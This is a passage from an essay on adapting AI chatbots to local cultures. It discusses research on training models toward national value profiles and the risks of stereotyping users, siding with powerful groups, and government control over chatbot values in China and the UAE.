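The training brought the models' scores closer to national profiles on nine cultural dimensions, cutting the average error by 15.7% for Japan to 27.7% for India. Just telling the model the user's country cut the error by 1.4% to 6.3%, which fits Pourdavood's finding that naming a country barely changes Claude's advice. But the five trained models remained much more alike than the countries are. They kept only about 18% of the variation between the national profiles, though another training method raised this to 30%. The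 profiles came from surveys of middle managers, who may not share their compatriots' views on family matters.

In a blind comparison, people in India, Brazil and Japan chose the trained model's reply over the original model's about 66% of the time. They were judging which reply was more typical of values in their country, not which one they would want for themselves. Someone in Delhi might recognise a reply as typically Indian because it resembles her uncle's advice, and still not want that advice.

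General surveys may also be a poor basis for a community's specification. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, studied more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Participants answered general questionnaires about values, chose situations they considered important and distinctive in their culture, and said which values should come first in each situation. Their questionnaire answers only weakly predicted these priorities, which could reverse from one topic to another. A person might put obedience first in a question about caring for parents and independence first in one about work.

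A community that wants to guide an AI should therefore discuss actual cases, such as the job abroad, instead of declaring that it values family. It should also consult a wide range of its members. Yao and colleagues found that drawing on only some demographic groups changed the resulting picture of a culture's values, so a document written by a few elders or professors could easily misdescribe the community it was for.

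### Stereotypes

The most immediate danger of local versions is that a chatbot will treat a user as typical of her country. As Agarwal and colleagues point out, a model that assumes she holds the average view risks stereotyping her, while one that ignores national tendencies may obscure real differences between cultures.

Pluralists, who want AI to accommodate many value systems, can reply that users should choose a local version themselves rather than have one assigned by location. This answers most of the objection, because a woman who picks a Confucian adviser hasn't been stereotyped, wherever she lives. The reply is weaker for people who never choose. OpenAI calls defaults "powerful", and a default set by country would reach every user who leaves the settings alone. A better default would be for the chatbot to ask how the user's family makes such decisions, which takes one sentence and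 assumes nothing about nationality.

### Siding with the powerful

A culture's average view includes what its more powerful members think the others should do. Agarwal and colleagues did not alter survey respondents' values, so if a respondent said that men have more right to a job than women, the training examples supported that view. On average, the trained models moved little towards national profiles on gender equality. The researchers suggest that safety training may have limited the change.

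If so, the resistance was welcome. Many people in a country may think women have less right to work than men, but that doesn't justify giving a woman there worse career advice. Such advice may not even represent her culture well, because the women who reject this view belong to that culture too.

Laukkonen and colleagues reply that no group should trap its members, and that local versions should rest on values that allow liberty and disagreement. This is a good reply for adults who can open another app, but the people who most need to leave a community's version are often the least able to. It gives less protection to a teenager whose parents chose the module, or to the 24-year-old woman if her father pays for the subscription and reads her conversations.

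The freedom to leave also favours some concepts of the person over others. Mill and Gyekye would defend it more readily than Menkiti would. Separate documents therefore still need a shared minimum, with at least one rule that some communities would not have written. Developers should accept this openly. A woman who is free to leave a demanding family can still choose to stay, but without that freedom she can't correct a mistake about what she owes it.

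### State control

Governments may also present their own wishes as their people's culture. Laukkonen and colleagues contrast their proposal with the approach in China, where the law requires generative AI to conform to "core socialist values" that the Communist Party sets.

American companies face similar pressure. Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, reported that OpenAI was working with the Emirati company G42 on a version of ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates, fitted to the country's language, political outlook and speech restrictions. The head of G42 is the UAE president's brother and national security adviser. OpenAI officials said the version was for the government's use. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's UAE deal with G42 shows AI models are cultural products*, one source said the UAE wanted the chatbot to take a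 political line consistent with the monarchy's.

Making a chatbot agree with the monarchy differs from making it speak Emirati Arabic, because it adapts the chatbot to a ruler rather than to a culture. No relational view of the person justifies adapting it to a ruler, and even a Confucian minister should argue with a ruler who is about to do wrong. OpenAI's policy offers limited protection, because its promises to present balanced facts and disclose omissions cover products OpenAI provides directly to consumers. They may not cover a version it builds for a government, although the red lines would still apply.

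Pluralists can fairly reply that a single global document also concentrates power in a few companies. Laukkonen and colleagues would spread authority over many bodies so that no company or government controls the values of every model. This protects people where they can use the alternatives. The Decoder reports that the global ChatGPT will remain available in the UAE, with notices when content breaks local rules, so residents will at least see that something is missing. In China, switching chatbots would not help, because every public chatbot must follow the same official values.
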